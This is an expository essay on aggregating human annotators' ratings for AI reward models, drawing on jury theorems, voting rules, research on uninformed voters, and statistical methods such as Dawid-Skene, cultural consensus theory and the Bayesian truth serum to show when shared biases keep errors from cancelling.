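Averaging preserves what the annotators' ratings have in common and reduces their independent errors. If the correlation between two annotators' ratings is ρ = 0.3, one annotator's rating predicts another's poorly. But the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.81, which means that the averages from two such panels of ten would be expected to correlate at 0.81.

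Agreement between panels is not yet evidence that they are measuring helpfulness. Let r be the correlation between a single rating and the construct. Then

correlation of the average with the construct = r × √(reliability of the average / ρ)

As k grows, the reliability approaches 1 and the correlation approaches r/√ρ. If r is also 0.3, this ceiling is about 0.55.

| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Correlation with the construct |
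|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.55 |

The ceiling exists because annotators can share biases as well as a view of the construct. If they all tend to rate long replies higher, averaging removes neither that tendency nor their shared judgement of helpfulness. In this example, helpfulness accounts for only about 30% of the variation the ratings share.

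With a single-rating correlation of 0.55 and the same reliability, the ceiling would be 1, and ten ratings would reach 0.90. The optimistic version of the cancelling argument assumes this case, where annotators share only the construct. Reliability is the same in both cases, so a developer who tracks only agreement between annotators cannot tell which case applies.

### Evidence from real electorates

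Larry Bartels tested the argument on American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). The hypothesis was that individual voters' departures from their fully informed choices cancel, giving the same result as a fully informed electorate would. Bartels later described the study in *How smart is the American voter?* as a check on how closely people's votes matched the ones they would have cast with full information.

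Nobody can observe those votes, so Bartels estimated them from surveys taken after the six elections from 1972 to 1992. He modelled how characteristics such as income, race and religion related to voting among the best-informed respondents, then used that relationship to predict how everyone else would have voted if they had known as much.

Bartels found that individual voters' probabilities of supporting a candidate differed from the fully informed estimates by about ten percentage points on average. Aggregation removed much of this difference but left a bias. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

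A bias of that size can decide a close election, though an average incumbent's bonus of five points probably decided none of these six. The incumbents who won, in 1972 and 1984, did so by about 23 and 18 points. The other three incumbents lost despite any bonus, and no incumbent ran in 1988. On this evidence, errors did not cancel exactly in the vote shares, but the weaker claim that the right candidate usually wins may still hold.

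Althaus applied a similar method to opinions on policy, using national election surveys from 1988, 1992 and 1996. According to a set of student notes on the book, *Althaus, S.L. (2003) Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2008), his main result was that between a fifth and a third of collective preferences would change if everyone were as well informed as the most knowledgeable respondents. The adjusted opinions were, for instance, less approving of presidents and Congress, and less conservative on the environment and equal rights. The notes also report his finding that poorly informed people often cluster on the same answer, while well-informed people spread out towards opposite ends. In such cases the well-informed opinions cancel out instead of the poorly informed ones, and the people who know least determine the result.

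Page has continued to defend collective opinion in *That Same Old Song*, a reply to Ilya Somin's book on political ignorance. Page accuses Somin of a fallacy of composition: inferring defects in public opinion from defects in individual opinions. That is a fair warning about much of the survey literature, but it does not answer Bartels or Althaus, who estimated the error in aggregate results.

A more serious objection is that people who follow politics closely may differ in personality or values from others of the same age, income and religion, and the model would then count the effects of those differences as effects of information. Two studies that gave people information reduce this worry. *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) used randomised experiments, in which such differences should balance out, and found that specific facts, such as the direction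 of the crime rate, changed people's political judgements. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the statistical method with deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public studies and discusses an issue before answering again. Both methods, applied to the same respondents, indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across a range of policy areas.

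Erikson, one of the defenders of aggregation, also replied to Althaus. Econlib's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* quotes his observation that Althaus's simulated public is more supportive of both free markets and taxation, and that information would push the poor furthest to the right on redistribution. This could mean that the simulation is flawed, or it could be a surprising fact about informed opinion. The post suggests that the result seems suspect mainly to left-wing readers. We can't tell which interpretation is right without an independent account of what poor voters would want if they knew more.

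The errors counted in these studies may reflect firm preferences rather than non-attitudes. Someone who votes for the incumbent because the challenger is unfamiliar may have a firm preference, but Bartels counts the vote as an error if more information would have changed it. The studies therefore measure how far choices depart from informed choices, and they do not determine q or b. They do show that people who know little about a decision can err in the same direction, and that such errors do not cancel out even in an electorate of millions.

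The nearest evidence on annotators comes from Ghafouri and colleagues' study of PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Annotators who were more consistent than the median gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Excluding the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistent answers lean towards permissiveness, so adding more of them would not remove the error.

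Some of this pattern could arise without any such lean. Random clicks on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so they lower the mean whenever attentive annotators average more than that. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 also has little room to be inconsistent. The reversed majorities are harder to explain this way if the line between harmful and harmless is at 50. But when each prompt has few ratings, removing any annotator can flip a close verdict. The 18.6% should therefore be compared with the share of verdicts that flip when researchers remove the same number of annotators at random.

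## The case for treating votes as evidence about a right answer

Defenders of aggregation can treat respondents like jurors judging a fact, without claiming that a vote count measures preferences. On this epistemic view, each response is evidence about a question that has a right answer, and pooling responses makes sense if it makes the right answer easier to find.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developers' own judgements to cases the developers have no time to consider, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority over how the system behaves because they represent the public. Developers who treat annotators as sources of evidence have a reason to listen when annotators disagree with them, as a doctor has a reason to take a colleague's contrary diagnosis seriously.

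If responses are evidence, some of the failures that Ghafouri and colleagues describe matter less. Few people already have an opinion about 17 × 24, but someone who works it out when asked still gives good evidence that the answer is 408. Guesses that favour neither answer dilute the other votes, as in the cancelling argument. Different readings of the question are still a problem, because the votes are then evidence about different things.

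### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the central result in 1785. Suppose a group chooses by majority between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. The theorem has two premises:

- *Competence:* every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
- *Independence:* learning that one voter is right or wrong tells us nothing about whether another is.

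If both hold, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one voter. For n voters,

probability of a correct majority = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

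where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. For 101 voters with p = 0.6, this comes to about 98%. If p is 0.4, it comes to about 2%, so a large group of voters who are usually wrong is almost certain to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) adds that the voters need not be equally good for the probability to approach 1, as long as they are competent on average. But adding weaker voters can then make a particular group worse.

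Under the same premises, 70 votes for A and 30 for B are very strong evidence that A is correct. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right whichever answer is correct, and A and B were equally likely beforehand. Each vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. The 40-vote margin therefore gives odds of 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to one, that A is correct.

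A reward model fitted to these votes predicts a 70% chance that a person will choose A, which is a different quantity. Coyne therefore suggests that a developer can defend recording only the majority answer for objective facts, but that someone studying a community's views should keep the percentage, because that is what they want to know.

### Voting rules as estimates of the truth

The theorem covers choices between two answers. For choices among several, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Christian List and Robert Goodin in which it is enough that each voter is more likely to name the correct answer than any particular wrong one, even if the correct answer is not expected to win a majority.

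Rankings are harder to analyse. Condorcet supposed that a voter puts any two options in the correct order with some probability above one half. The most likely true ranking is then the one that agrees with the largest number of the voters' pairwise judgements. Condorcet worked this out for two and three options, and Peyton Young extended it to any number of options two centuries later.

The earlier colour example shows how this works if red, blue and green stand for three translations that five people rank by accuracy. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Each person makes three pairwise judgements, so there are 15 in all.

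| Possible true ranking | Judgements that agree with it |
|---|---|
| Blue, red, green | 11 of 15 |
| Red, blue, green | 10 of 15 |
| Red, green, blue | 9 of 15 |
| Blue, green, red | 6 of 15 |
| Green, blue, red | 5 of 15 |
| Green, red, blue | 4 of 15 |

The most likely ranking has blue first, but blue is not necessarily the translation most likely to be best. The probability that a translation is best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put it first. Both rankings with red first fit the votes fairly well, while one ranking with blue first fits very well and the other fits badly. If all six rankings were equally likely before the votes, then at p = 0.55 red is best with probability 44% and blue with probability 40%. At p = 0.7, blue is best with probability 62% and red with probability 37%. Blue becomes more likely than red to be best when p rises above about 0.59.

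Young (1988) explains in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet thought an option that beats every other by a majority is the most likely to be best, but that Borda's rule gives a better estimate in some situations. When people vote to find the truth, the choice between Borda and majority rules therefore depends partly on how accurate the voters are.

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) started from familiar voting rules and asked whether any pattern of independent errors would make each rule's result the most likely right answer. Such a pattern exists for Borda. With three options, it is enough that voters put the best option first, second or third with probabilities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. For plurality voting, which counts only first places, a ratio of 2 : 1 : 1 works. Anyone who finds a rule's ratio implausible has a reason to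 look for another rule.

No error model with independent votes makes Copeland's winner always the best explanation of the votes. If votes are independent and an option best explains each of two separate sets of votes, it must also best explain the combined set, because the probabilities multiply. But Copeland can change its winner when two groups that agree are merged. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, has the same problem. Conitzer and Sandholm describe two groups of 13 voters that each elect the same candidate. When the groups vote together, that candidate has the fewest first places and is eliminated first.

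This affects developers who take a majority on each pair before fitting a reward model, because that procedure ranks options by Copeland's rule. They can't defend the ranking as the most likely truth given independent errors, but they can still argue that with enough competent voters on every pair, each majority will be right and so will the ranking. A standard reward model is a maximum-likelihood estimate, but it uses the Bradley-Terry error model, in which annotators are more reliable when two replies differ more in quality.

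This argument depends heavily on independence. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that without it, every voting rule gives the best estimate under some error model, because we can assume that voters never produce a set of votes on which the rule fails.

### Why competence and independence rarely hold together

Secret ballots do not give votes the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem requires, because voters who never meet may still have read the same misleading report. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that the theorem's assumptions of competence and independence are each plausible, but under different notions of probability.

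In most criminal cases the evidence is not misleading, so across many cases a judge is probably right more than half the time. This supports competence for a case drawn at random. But the judges' errors in such a case are correlated, because they hear the same witnesses. If 99 of the first 100 judges got a case wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, and the next judge probably got it wrong too.

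If we hold fixed everything the judges have in common in one particular case, including the evidence and their discussions, only private differences remain, such as how well each judge slept. Independence is then plausible, but competence no longer is, because the shared evidence may be misleading. For example, most judges will convict an innocent defendant who has confessed to protect the real murderer. An observer usually can't tell whether the evidence is misleading without already knowing the right verdict.

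*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes a jury in which the facts of the case affect the shared evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation, but even an ideal observer is wrong when the evidence is misleading. The probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth.

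Annotators who judge a reply from its text alone are in a similar position. If the reply supports a false claim with a plausible but invented reference, they all see the same reference. Suppose that this sort of thing happens in 20% of cases, and that each annotator interprets the evidence correctly with probability 0.6. Competence is then 0.6 in four cases out of five and 0.4 in the fifth. With 101 annotators, the majority is right in

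0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 79%

of cases. More annotators bring this closer to 80% but never past it.

The 70 to 30 vote also becomes much weaker evidence for A. Under full independence, it gave odds of 11 million to one that A was right. Here the odds are only about four to one, because a clear majority for A means either that A is right and the evidence was sound, or that A is wrong and the evidence was misleading. A 100 to 0 vote would give the same odds. Dietrich and List conclude that even a unanimous vote of ten million jurors may fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

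### A theorem with weaker premises

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) see Condorcet's conclusion as a sign that something is wrong with the premises. By their calculation, if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority would be right with probability 0.99999999987, which would make modern democracies practically infallible on yes-or-no questions.

They replace both premises. Votes need to be independent only for a given problem, where the problem includes all the influences that voters share. Competence may vary from problem to problem, but voters must face problems on which they are right 60% of the time at least as often as problems on which they are right 40% of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of values equally far above and below 50%. Under these premises, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones. But as groups grow, their accuracy approaches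 the share of problems on which voters are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time.

The condition on competence requires more than being right on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half the problems are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are slightly misleading, with each voter right 49% of the time. The voters are right 74% of the time overall, but they fail the condition because they face problems on which they are right 49% of the time and none on which they are right 51% of the time. The last column of the table shows the results of this example for groups of different sizes.

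| Voters | Competence always 0.6 | 0.6 in 80% of cases, 0.4 in 20% | 0.99 in half of cases, 0.49 in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 74% |
| 11 | 75% | 65% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% | 71% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% | 63% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 80% | 51% |

In the last column, one voter is more reliable than ten thousand, because a single voter gets nearly half of the misleading problems right by luck, while a very large group gets almost none right.

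The weaker theorem also suggests spending an annotation budget on better-informed annotators rather than more of them. In the middle column, going from 100 annotators to 1,000 gains about one percentage point. Giving the annotators time to look up references might halve the share of misleading cases, which would raise the ceiling from 80% to 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly argue that their theorem restores the importance of education and deliberation, which seem unnecessary if large crowds are infallible.

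A developer can test the new competence premise on questions whose answers are already known, which is easier than finding out whether one particular question is misleading. The difficulty is that developers most need annotators for questions without known answers, and people may be misled more often on those. (Statistical methods that estimate each annotator's accuracy from patterns of agreement try to do without known answers, at the price of further assumptions.)

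### How many votes a hundred annotators are worth

Correlation gives a rough measure of how much information shared errors remove. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between any two voters' scores. If one score has variance v, then the share of correct votes among n voters has variance

v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent voters, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

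m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 100 annotators and a correlation of r = 0.1, the effective number of independent annotators is 100/10.9, or about 9. With a thousand annotators and the same correlation it is 9.9, and it cannot exceed 1/r = 10 however many annotators are added.

The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but doesn't by itself give the majority's accuracy. Even small correlations can matter a great deal. In the example where 20% of cases mislead everyone, r is only about 0.026. A developer comparing annotators in pairs would hardly notice a correlation that small, yet it is enough to keep the majority in a group of any size from exceeding 80% accuracy.

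Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a partial check of Condorcet's premises. Taking the majority of three labels raised the labelers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers' labels were the right answers, and each labeler had an independent 72% chance of matching them on every item, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. The actual improvement was therefore a little over half of what would be expected under Condorcet's premises. Shared errors, items of unequal difficulty or inconsistency among the researchers could explain the shortfall.

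Ghafouri and colleagues do not estimate r for harm ratings, which would require an independent standard of harm. But they find that inconsistent annotators lean towards permissive ratings. This is a reason to suspect shared errors, which the jury theorem does not protect against.

### Coherent judges and an incoherent verdict

Many questions depend on the answers to others, and pooling votes on such questions can go wrong even when every voter reasons correctly. Suppose three judges must decide whether a tenant broke a lease by keeping a dog. They agree that the tenant broke it if and only if the tenant kept a dog and the lease forbade dogs.

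| | Did the tenant keep a dog? | Did the lease forbid dogs? | Did the tenant break the lease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. This is the discursive dilemma, or doctrinal paradox. The tenant loses if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if it votes on the conclusion directly.

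If the votes are evidence, the court should prefer the procedure more likely to find the truth. Suppose that the tenant did keep a dog and the lease did forbid it, and that each judge is right about each premise with probability 0.7, independently. Each judge then accepts both premises, and so reaches the right conclusion, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With 101 judges, voting on the premises almost always gives the right verdict, while voting on the conclusion gives it only about 42% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voting on the conclusion can do better if people are good at judging the conclusion but bad at judging its parts. For example, an experienced editor may recognise an unreliable article without being able to say which sentence is false.

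Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to ask annotators for an overall verdict or for its components. Coyne cites a 2022 Google DeepMind project in which annotators judged whether replies broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Someone then has to decide how to combine the annotators' answers, and the answers themselves provide no evidence about how to do that.

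### Which questions have a right answer

All of this assumes that there is a correct answer and that it does not depend on the vote. Dietrich gives two clear cases. In the first, the group judges a factual claim, such as whether carbon dioxide emissions cause climate change. In the second, its members share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, as when friends who all want the cheaper of two day trips disagree about which is cheaper.

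Many annotation tasks have a right answer that annotators can get wrong, such as whether a reply gives the right date for a battle or whether a piece of code runs. Questions about other people's reactions can have right answers too. "Would most users find this reply offensive?" is a question about a population, and a developer could check the annotators' predictions with a survey.

Coyne points out that collecting evidence about facts requires a different design from collecting evidence about a community's views. A developer who wants facts should look for expertise and can treat agreement between annotators as a good sign. The simplest way to learn a community's views is to poll a representative sample, and disagreement is then part of the result. Removing annotators because they disagree with the rest may improve a measurement of facts, but it will distort a measurement of opinion.

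The case is weaker for tone, because two people who disagree about whether a reply is pleasantly informal may just have different tastes, and then neither has made an error that voting could correct. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have right answers and what makes those answers right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that jury theorems do not require moral facts independent of human beings, and that a standard constructed by a society would be enough if it existed before the vote.

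The jury theorem also requires everyone to vote on the same question, which may not happen when annotators choose the standard. Coyne classes a 2022 Anthropic project as an example of the evidence role, partly because its researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But the researchers also let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. If the workers settled on different interpretations, the theorem does not apply to their combined answers.

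Political neutrality could have an independent standard, but a developer would have to choose it. The developer could define a model as neutral if it treats matching requests about rival parties alike, which can be tested by swapping the parties' names. The developer could instead require that supporters of both parties regard the model's replies as fair, which would take a survey. A model could pass one test and fail the other, so 70 votes for "neutral" are hard to interpret until the developer says which standard the annotators were applying.

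The developer might reply that "neutral" just means whatever most annotators call neutral. The majority would then be right by definition, so its vote would no longer be evidence about an independent right answer. The vote would instead decide what counts as neutral, which is closer to what Amartya Sen calls the aggregation of interests than to the aggregation of judgements. The developer would then need to explain why these annotators should decide.

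## The case for estimating and correcting response errors

When some observers are careless or biased, statisticians usually estimate how each one errs and correct for it rather than discard the dataset. On this view, the evidence about annotators is a reason to build a better model of how responses arise, and the responses can then be aggregated using that model.

Annotators' errors are hard to estimate because nobody has the right answers to check their responses against. Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records, even though the patient's true answer may never be known.

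### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The method starts from a guess at the answers and improves it:

1. Give each question a provisional answer, such as the majority's.
2. Treat the provisional answers as correct and work out how often each annotator errs.
3. Re-estimate the answer to each question, giving more weight to annotators who err less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

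Suppose five annotators answer ten questions, each with options A and B. Annotators 1 and 2 always give the same answer. Annotators 3, 4 and 5 each agree with them on five of the first nine questions, and at least one of the three agrees with them on each of those nine. On question 10, annotators 1 and 2 choose A and the other three choose B.

On question 10, annotators 1 and 2 chose A and the other three chose B. Measured against the majority's answers, annotators 1 and 2 are right on nine questions out of ten, and the others on six. If A and B start out equally likely, each vote for A from a 90% accurate annotator multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each vote for B from a 60% accurate annotator divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds on A are therefore 9 × 9 / 1.5³ = 24 to 1, even though most annotators chose B.

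| Annotators | Answer to question 10 | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | B | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In the second round, the algorithm compares the annotators' responses with the revised answers. Annotators 3, 4 and 5 now appear to be guessing at random, and the odds on A rise to thousands to one.

Dawid and Skene's full model allows for bias as well as carelessness. It gives each annotator j a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, whose entry C_j(t, y) is the chance that j answers y when the true answer is t. Step 3 then uses

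probability that the true answer is t ∝ π(t) × product over annotators of C_j(t, y_j)

where π(t) is the share of questions with true answer t, and y_j is the answer that j gave. Take an annotator who calls 90% of harmful replies harmful, but also 50% of harmless ones. When this annotator says "harmful", the odds on harmful rise only by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. When the annotator says "harmless", the odds on harmless rise by a factor of 0.5/0.1 = 5. An annotator who chooses the first option whatever the question has the same chance of giving each answer under every true answer, so their votes multiply the odds by 1 and change nothing. Here the model does better than the argument that errors cancel, which has no answer to errors that all lean one way.

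The method can work well when a right answer exists. *BayesPath* (2026) adapted it to an AI system that identifies tissue on microscope slides. Without using the correct labels, the algorithm recovered the system's main mistakes, such as mistaking heart for muscle.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data, where the true answer for each pair of replies can be that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. The two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each have several annotators per comparison. When votes were weighted equally, about 12% of comparisons in each dataset were ties. Among the estimated answers, 29% were ties in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and Huang and colleagues dropped these from training. They also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed.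 In one test, this raised a model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult user requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, though a few other scores fell slightly.

The data limit how far anyone can trust the individual estimates. Some MultiPref annotators had labelled so little that their reliability scores were unstable. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead, which means "Annotator 3" may be many different people. Finer rating scales require more data, because with five categories a confusion matrix has 20 free probabilities for each annotator. *AGORA* (2026), which studies how to combine AI judges, adds that the model is misspecified if quality varies continuously rather than falling into classes.

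Huang and colleagues state their main assumption openly: "a latent true preference exists" for each comparison. They say this preference may be only a statistical summary of conflicting answers, not an objectively correct one. But the algorithm scores every annotator by how well their answers match this preference.

### Testing for a single answer key

Anthropologists have a method that tests this assumption. Romney, Weller and Batchelder published cultural consensus theory in 1986 for researchers who interview people about an unfamiliar culture and don't know which answers are correct. In the simplest version, the questions are true or false. Each person knows the culture's answer with probability D, called their competence, and otherwise guesses true or false with equal probability.

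Two people certainly match if both know the answer, and match half the time if either of them guesses. A little algebra gives

2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = D₁ × D₂

Suppose that persons 1 and 2 match on 86% of questions, persons 1 and 3 on 72.5%, and persons 2 and 3 on 70%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.81, so person 1 knows 90% of the answers. The same method shows that person 2 knows 80% and person 3 knows 50%. The researcher can then weight their answers and recover the answer key.

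With four or more people, there are more pairs than competences, so the model can fail to fit the data. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 agree well above chance, as do persons 3 and 4, but that anyone from the first pair agrees with anyone from the second only half the time, which is the chance rate. Then D₁ × D₃ must be zero, so person 1 or person 3 knows nothing. But someone who knows nothing could not agree with their partner above chance. No set of competences fits, and the researcher concludes that there is no single answer key. Developers can use this test to detect some of the differences in how annotators read words like "helpful", which can't be seen from one annotator's consistent answers.

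Many of the comparisons in Huang and colleagues' data probably have no single correct answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreements in the same two datasets and sorted samples of them by cause. More than 75% involved causes such as the length or complexity of the replies, or an ambiguous request. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a reply of 356 words and one of 53. An annotator who prefers short replies makes no mistake by choosing the shorter one. But if most of the others prefer long replies, a model that assumes one true answer per comparison will score that annotator as unreliable and give their votes less weight on every other question too.

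Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that give each reply a distribution of scores, so that a reply people disagree about has a wider spread than one everyone finds mediocre. They don't assume that each reply has a single correct score, but they still treat each label as a report of somebody's view.

### Annotators who guess and questions that are hard

Dawid and Skene's model gives an annotator the same error rates on every question. Item response models, which psychometricians developed for school and aptitude tests, let the question matter too. One such model, GLAD, appears in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026):

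probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the question is. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1, but only 55% of the time when β = 0.1. An annotator with α = 0 guesses at random on every question, and everyone guesses at random on a question with β = 0, as they might when asked to rate a reply to "Hello". The model cannot represent an annotator who is generally attentive but has no view on one question that other people care about.

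Something similar is possible for reward models. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare, adds annotator-specific parameters to the Bradley-Terry model so that it does not overfit single questions. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, go further and model guessing directly. If g is the share of comparisons on which a given rater guesses, then

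P(rater chooses A over B) = (1 − g) × (Bradley-Terry probability) + g × 1/2

In the running example's terms, this model includes a class of responses that express no preference and fixes b at one half. Fitting it also estimates the probability that each response was a guess. For a rater with g = 0.5, when the scores predict that 90% of informed raters would choose A, a vote for A has a 36% chance of being a guess and a vote for B has an 83% chance.

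Aczel and colleagues tested the model on human ratings of image compression systems. They repeatedly sampled raters and measured how often each method agreed with an official leaderboard on the top system. With raters whose vision and displays had not been checked, the new model agreed 61% of the time and a standard Bayesian Bradley-Terry model 24%. With screened raters, both agreed about 99% of the time. The new model needs several raters who each make many comparisons, and it does not account for the order in which options appear.

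It also treats a rater who persistently disagrees with the others as someone who guesses, because g cannot exceed 1. Persistent disagreement about image quality may usually reflect poor judgement, but that is harder to claim about a contested political question.

### Asking people what others will say

All these methods need the same people to answer many questions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, get extra information from one question by also asking people to predict how others will answer it.

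When asked if Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, since it is a large and famous city in that state. The few who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and they expect to be outvoted. On average, people therefore overestimate the yes vote, which makes "no", the correct answer, more popular than predicted. The proposed rule is to choose this "surprisingly popular" answer.

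Prelec and colleagues prove that a developer could not get the same result by asking people how confident they are, even if respondents were perfectly rational. In their example, two questions produce the same votes and the same confidence but have opposite answers. On the Philadelphia question, 67% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 95% would if it were yes. The other question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. There, 67% would say yes if the true answer were yes, and 17% would if it were no. Respondents know these percentages and how likely each answer was beforehand, but not which answer is true.

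| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

In tests on 490 questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions of the vote were close to an even split and so gave the rule little information.

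This rule is for questions with right answers. If 60% of an office prefers coffee and people predicted 70%, then tea is surprisingly popular, but most of the office still prefers coffee. For matters of taste, the same comparison can serve as an incentive. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, scores each answer by

score = log(actual share of the answer / predicted share)

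where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 70 of 100 people choose A and the predicted share was 80%, people who chose A score −0.13 and people who chose B score 0.41. Honesty pays because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who prefers B will usually expect B to be more common than the average person predicts, and so expects to score best by saying B, provided that others are honest too.

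The theorem depends on strong assumptions about how people form predictions. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) doubt that any real survey meets them, but they tested the method anyway. In one experiment, 133 people saw 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, and said which they recognised. People who could earn $25 for a high score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a control group did, and about as many of the real ones. They also spent almost a minute longer on the survey, so the payment may have reduced carelessness as well as boasting.

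Somebody with no preference between A and B has no honest answer if those are the only options. If the question also offers "no preference", the score gives such people a reason to choose it, and the number who do is a direct estimate of q. Of all the methods here, this comes closest to asking respondents whether they have a preference, which a vote count does not show.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

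When annotators err in the same way, they agree more, so models that estimate accuracy from agreement give them higher scores. In the ten-question example, annotators 1 and 2 received almost perfect accuracy scores because they never disagreed with each other, but they would also never disagree if both always chose the longer reply.

The first ambiguity is that responses alone cannot distinguish a two-answer Dawid-Skene model from its mirror image. If we swap the answers throughout the hidden key and reverse each annotator's accuracy, so that someone who was right 90% of the time is now wrong 90% of the time, every possible set of responses has the same probability as before. The algorithm settles on the original version only because it starts from the majority's answers, which in effect assumes that most annotators beat chance. Researchers often add this assumption explicitly. The *Empirical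 Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used the method to combine labels from two AI classifiers, chose prior probabilities that favoured accurate classifiers and anchored the estimates with 400 human labels. A developer measuring preferences has no such labels unless someone has already established what people prefer.

The assumption that annotators beat chance does not remove a second ambiguity. Let u be how strongly the annotators prefer A to B, with a negative value if they prefer B. Let c be a bias towards A that they all share, perhaps because A is longer. Suppose that each annotator's chance of answering A depends on the sum u + c, along with personal parameters for carelessness and taste. Now compare two cases:

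- u = 1 and c = 0, so the annotators prefer A and have no bias.
- u = −1 and c = 2, so they prefer B but a shared bias outweighs the preference.

The sum is 1 in both cases, so each annotator has the same chance of answering A in both, and each pattern of responses is as likely in one case as in the other. Any statistic a researcher computes from the responses, including agreement rates, reliability scores and the test for a single key, therefore has the same distribution in both. Adding annotators does not help to tell the cases apart, and neither does adding questions if each has its own u and c.

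The standard account of reward models avoids this problem by assumption. In Sun and colleagues' version, the difference between an annotator's biases towards two replies is centred on zero. If all annotators instead lean towards reply A by an amount c, the fitted model adds c to A's score.

Some developers include reply length in the model and subtract its effect, but they must first decide that a liking for long replies is a bias. Zhang and colleagues treat the same liking as a matter of individual taste, and the responses are compatible with either description.

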